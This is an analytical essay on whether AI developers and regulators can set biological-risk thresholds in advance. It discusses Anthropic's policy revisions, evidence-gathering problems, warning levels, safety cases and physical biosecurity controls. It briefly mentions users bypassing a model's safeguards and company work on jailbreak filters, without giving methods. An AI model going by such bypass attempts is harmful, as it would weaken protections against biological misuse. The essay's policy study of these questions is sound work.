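The first premise is in some tension with the third. If the signs are hard to interpret, people may not be able to describe an observable danger point. Panjabi's bird flu alert shows how the two premises can both be true, because a death in one village was ambiguous, but epidemiologists knew how to look for sustained spread between people. For AI, the equally clear event would be a successful attack, which comes too late. Supporters of early thresholds therefore need an event that happens before an attack but is easier to interpret than a test score.

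### Ambiguous warnings

Anthropic's experience supports the claim that the signs are ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the latest rewrite of the company's policy, gives a personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He reports that more than nine months after taking precautions over Claude Opus 4, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

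Warnings are clearer in cybersecurity than in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that cybersecurity experts had warned for years that AI models were passing the milestones that would make them useful for real attacks. An AI system can find and exploit a software weakness entirely on a computer, whereas biological harm also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects danger in biology to appear as a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear threshold.

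If that is right, any threshold is partly arbitrary, but it can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also partly arbitrary, and it works because drivers and police can measure speed in the same way. Biological uplift has no agreed measure, which is a more serious problem than the lack of a natural boundary.

### Judgement under pressure

In 2026, the US government had to make a hurried decision of this kind about hacking. After Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. The haste does not show that the decision was wrong, but SecureBio blamed the lack of any established process and argued that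 improvising would be far more dangerous in biology, where the risk is harder to measure.

Pressure remains even when a threshold is written in advance, but it can shift from the choice of response to the measurement of a model's abilities. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, if the company had declared that a model had crossed the next biological threshold, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wished it weren't in that position.

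The incentive Karnofsky described is plausible, though he was defending the decision to drop the commitment and so had a reason to stress its drawbacks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI, thought that keeping the pause commitment alongside its escape clause would have created a similar incentive, because the company could have gone ahead by arguing that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

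One remedy is to have someone other than the developer test the model. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses. SecureBio also proposes legal protection for developers that submit their models for testing and fix the problems found, to give them a reason to look for problems. The case for setting a threshold in advance is therefore stronger when an outsider judges whether a model has crossed it.

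### Whether experts can describe the danger

The third premise faces the most serious objection. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by researchers from universities, research institutes and AI companies including Cohere, argues that a claim about AI and biological risk needs a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a reliable way to test that account. The paper found neither in late 2024.

They compared four studies of language models. One had no group using only the internet, so it couldn't show what the models added. Of the others, RAND's planning exercise and OpenAI's 100-person study found no statistically significant uplift, while Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without fully describing its methods. The same contractor had taken part in all three. They also knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack. They wanted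 researchers to analyse everything an attack requires, including materials, skills and laboratories, instead of testing only the information a model can provide.

The same problem affected biological design tools. The paper found little research on how the tools would change the laboratory work that turns a design into a physical product. It also expected progress to be irregular, because biological data is expensive to produce and often private, and this irregularity would make it hard to predict when the tools would become dangerous.

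Their conclusion about the models of the time soon needed updating. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models to be approaching "high risk". The earlier authors had allowed for this, calling biological harm from AI a future risk that it would be irresponsible to dismiss.

Their criticism of the methods has held up better. Researchers have since run trials with proper control groups, but the largest laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of success rates, and nobody has measured how much success in a laboratory raises the chance of a pandemic. Researchers still don't know enough to set an exact threshold.

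Supporters can reply that this is a reason to write a rough threshold now and improve it later. Researchers who don't know what result would matter can't design a study to look for it. Karnofsky hoped that company policies would encourage developers to connect their tests to specific threats, and he thinks the policies have had some success.

Regulators and companies already act as if a threshold can be set in advance. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, they must decide in advance which levels would be unacceptable, rather than use their discretion around the time of release. According to CSET, they must also compare their risk estimates with acceptance criteria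 they have already set. The Frontier Model Forum has reported an emerging consensus among its members and outside experts on a core biological threshold, at which a model may need more assessment or stronger safeguards.

People can agree on the general idea of a threshold without defining it in observable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count as either.

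### Whether AI is the right place for the line

Someone could accept all three premises and still think the threshold should apply to something other than AI. *AI Biorisk* (2024), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, calls AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target". Ball thought that anyone with the expertise and equipment to make a new weapon probably wouldn't need AI, and that anyone without them would gain little from it.

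Ball's main argument is that a rule about models would be hard to enforce. Software spreads like other knowledge, he argued, and a model that only a few companies can build today will soon be cheap to match. The French company Mistral had just released a free model that equalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on standard tests at about a quarter of its size. People planning an attack would ignore a rule that legitimate businesses obeyed. To enforce it on everyone, Ball argued, a government would have to remove open models and scientific data from the internet, which would require something like China's national firewall.

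Ball would instead regulate the physical steps, with export controls on DNA synthesis equipment, screening of DNA orders, and identity checks at laboratories that customers operate remotely. Governments can regulate specialised equipment without restricting what people may write or publish.

Some of this is out of date. General-purpose models have since designed new proteins that worked in a laboratory, although Ball didn't expect a language model to produce scientific insights that nobody already had. The argument about enforcement is strong for tools that anyone can download, but much weaker for a model that a company runs on its own computers. A threshold for that model only has to bind the company, because an attacker who ignores the law still has to get past the company's filters.

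Even a temporary restriction can help. Before releasing its Mythos model more widely, Anthropic gave early access to selected companies and government agencies, which let them find and fix weaknesses in their software. Biological defences usually take much longer to build, so a few months' delay would give less protection.

Controls on physical steps also need a threshold, since somebody has to decide which DNA orders a supplier should refuse. Edward You, who as an FBI agent helped develop the 2010 US guidance on screening, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that officials had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. They drew up lists of worrying sequences to identify dangerous orders, but did much less to assess intent.

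Governments can regulate AI and the physical steps together. Ball later became the main staff writer of the US AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. The plan called for better testing of AI models as well as DNA screening.

### Whether to commit now

The conclusion follows only if committing early to an imperfect line does less harm than deciding late, which the premises don't state. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking society into a poor arrangement. Karnofsky made a related point about company policies, which is that a commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the situation correctly, but gets in the way of doing the right thing if it didn't.

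Others reply that imperfect thresholds still force people to prepare, and Karnofsky himself provides some of the best evidence for this. He believes that Anthropic's protections against *jailbreaks* (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) are stronger than they would have been without the policy. Researchers prioritized better filters largely because of pressure from the policy. The work also required many departments to cooperate, including people with other priorities and different opinions about what was dangerous, and a public goal gave them a shared reason to do it.

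The policy's benefits were uneven. It focused Anthropic's security work on a few measures, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected ordinary security as a result. The goals for later thresholds were so far out of reach that they created little urgency. He concluded that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. This is one insider's opinion, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. A public goal also doesn't guarantee complete protection, since Anthropic's biological filters didn't cover contractors for 11 months.

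Karnofsky also thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Anthropic had wanted a line early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Those aims call for different amounts of evidence, so it may be possible to set a threshold in advance for modest precautions but not for drastic ones.

### Lopsided evidence

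Even a well-written threshold can fail if one answer is much easier to support than the other. The news site gentic.news took its argument about unclear evidence from *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The post points out that nobody can ethically test whether a model could help make and use a new biological weapon from beginning to end, so evaluators have to test parts of the process or harmless substitutes. They need evidence that covers nearly the whole process to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one part that is missing or uncertain. The verdict therefore tends towards "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

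A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a threshold requires ability at six stages, and each stage has its own test that is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The table compares two rules for raising an alarm.

| Rule | Chance of an alarm for a model able at all six stages | Chance of an alarm for a model able at only three |
|---|---|---|
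| All six tests must be positive | 53% | Less than 0.1% |
| At least four must be positive | 98% | 20% |

If six independent tests each detect 90% of the models that are over the threshold, a company that requires all six to be positive would miss nearly half of those models, because only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, would test positive every time.

It is less certain that this drift explains what companies have done. When companies make precautionary designations, they do the opposite and treat doubt as a reason for protection. Anthropic's policy no longer implied a pause when it placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 below CB-2, so fear of having to pause can't fully explain that verdict. The drift might explain it, but Anthropic might also have reached it because it was correct. Outside reviewers agreed with the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1.

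The post's complaint about the protections for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is sounder. Anthropic chose to add them, but no commitment required it to.

### Intermediate warning levels

The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Each level would correspond to progress on a particular bottleneck and use data a company can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how often a human has to correct the model. The company would decide in advance which result triggers which protection. Partial evidence would count in favour of more caution, and the company would have to justify not acting on it.

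This makes the third premise easier to satisfy, since describing one measurable step is simpler than describing when a pandemic becomes likely. But someone still has to choose the steps and cut-offs, and the post's author admits lacking the expertise to define them. The tests may also become too easy for models, as most of the common biology tests have. Warning levels would need new automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks, and *Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, asks developers and outside organisations to write them.

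Requiring fewer positive tests causes more false alarms. In the invented example, requiring only four catches 98% of the models that are over the threshold, but also raises an alarm for 20% of those that can manage only half the stages. If ten models in every hundred were over the threshold and the other 90 could manage only half the stages, the rule would produce about 28 alarms, and 18 of them would be false.

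Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Eighteen false alarms may be acceptable for finding nearly all of the dangerous models if each leads to another month of testing, but they would do real damage to research if each led to a ban on biological questions. Anthropic has already had to remove most of Fable 5's biology blocks to reduce false positives. Karnofsky feared that a company that slowed down on its own without strong evidence would mostly seem to be "crying wolf", which could make a later warning less believable. The post also warns against claiming on weak evidence that a model has crossed a red line. Warning levels should therefore trigger mild responses that are easy to reverse.

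### When a company rewords its threshold

The doubt about CB-2's new wording applies to any threshold that a company changes as its models approach it. The company may have changed the threshold because it had better evidence, or to keep its models from crossing it.

Stelling and her co-authors compared successive versions of two companies' policies. Google DeepMind replaced a fairly specific description of dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities with the phrase "uplift in reference scenarios". It also began to allow decisions based on how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Stelling and her colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but noted that a company might simplify a public document while improving what it does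 internally.

They recommend a change log that gives the reason for each revision. This helps, but a company can give a plausible reason for almost any change. Several other facts would help outsiders tell whether a company revised a threshold because it had learned something or to avoid being bound by it.

| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests moving the line |
|---|---|---|
| When did the company make the change? | Before it knew how the next model would score | After the results, or just before a release |
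| What new evidence did it cite? | Evidence about how attacks work | Only the difficulty of complying |
| Which way do its revisions go? | Some make the rules stricter | Nearly all make them looser |
| How does the current model do under the old wording? | The company publishes both verdicts | The company publishes only the new one |
| Who approved the change? | Someone independent of the release decision | Only those who wanted the release |

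The model's result under the old wording would be the most informative, and working it out would take little effort because the company already has the test results. If the model is below both the old and new thresholds, the change made no difference to that release. If it is above the old threshold but below the new one, the company has to explain why the old one was wrong.

By these standards, Anthropic's overall revision in February 2026 does fairly well on openness, because the company explained its reasons at length and named the commitments it was dropping. Karnofsky preferred to make the change early, since dropping a commitment at the last moment would have sent other companies a much worse signal. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to leaving in place promises the company wouldn't keep. The later rewording of CB-2 does worse, because it came two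 weeks before a major release with only a phrase of explanation.

Many people had relied on the old commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying in almost every conversation on the subject that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed for revision, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. Even a justified revision makes the next threshold less believable.

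### Alternatives to a fixed line

Instead of setting a threshold in advance, a company could write what safety engineers call a *safety case* for each model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A company might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would prevent harm even if it has one. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a step in this direction. A safety case can cover the whole chain from a model's answer to an outbreak, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends. A company can also write it more honestly if no particular conclusion forces it to stop work.

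However, the company writes the safety case after it has seen the results, when it has the strongest reasons to approve the model. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until independent reviewers play a larger role. A safety case also still needs a standard, because readers can't judge whether it succeeds without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

Another option is to keep a fixed line but act well before a model reaches it. Stelling and her co-authors recommend such safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. A margin has to cover the time needed to respond and the error in the tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models gain four points a month on some test, that restrictions take six months to put in place, and that the score could be wrong by ten points. Work on the restrictions has to begin when a model scores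 34 points below the danger level (4 × 6 + 10). If the score is exact, the restrictions take effect two and a half months earlier than needed.

That is a modest burden, but the calculation assumes steady progress and a known danger level. Models often improve in jumps, and experts don't know where the danger level is in biology. If they could be wrong by 50 points instead of ten, the restrictions could arrive more than a year early. A wide margin protects the public from mistakes, but it also restricts more harmless research.

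Some defences work even if nobody knows when a model has crossed a threshold. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, says that the vast majority of what should be done to reduce biological risk has "nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, agrees that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would bring the most benefit for the money. Jasper Götting of SecureBio recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one can stop what another misses.

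Screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and making vaccines quickly don't depend on a correct forecast about AI. That is a great advantage, because experts expected some AI abilities to arrive years later than they did. Edward You adds that AI can also improve the defences, and he wants people to pay at least as much attention to that as to the threat.

These defences are far from complete. Screening in the United States doesn't bind the whole private market, and outbreak detection remains too reactive, according to the Belfer Center. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* warns that effective screening is not on track to arrive before high-risk models are widely available. In 2025 the Trump administration also laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services. Until these defences are ready, a government that relied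 on them alone would have to accept the remaining danger, so it might still want limits on AI models.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of practical skill mainly stops attackers. Batalis points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to settle the question. It is also uncertain how well test scores predict success in a laboratory, how long restricting leading models would keep the same abilities from attackers, and whether companies with written thresholds prepare better because of them. Larger trials could narrow the disagreement about test scores, and the history of model releases could show how quickly freely available models catch up with leading ones.

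Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, argues that officials deciding whether an increase in risk is acceptable should consider the technology's benefits and society's ethical norms as well as the size of the increase. Two officials might agree that a model adds 100 expected deaths a year and speeds up the search for new medicines, but disagree about whether the possible cures justify the danger.

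People also disagree about whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe or regulators should have to prove that it is dangerous. The first approach hurts scientists and patients when a harmless model stays restricted, while the second exposes the public to the risk until the evidence comes in. Ball values free inquiry highly and fears the powers a government would need to control software. Someone more concerned with preventing a rare catastrophe could accept his account of how software spreads and still want the restriction.
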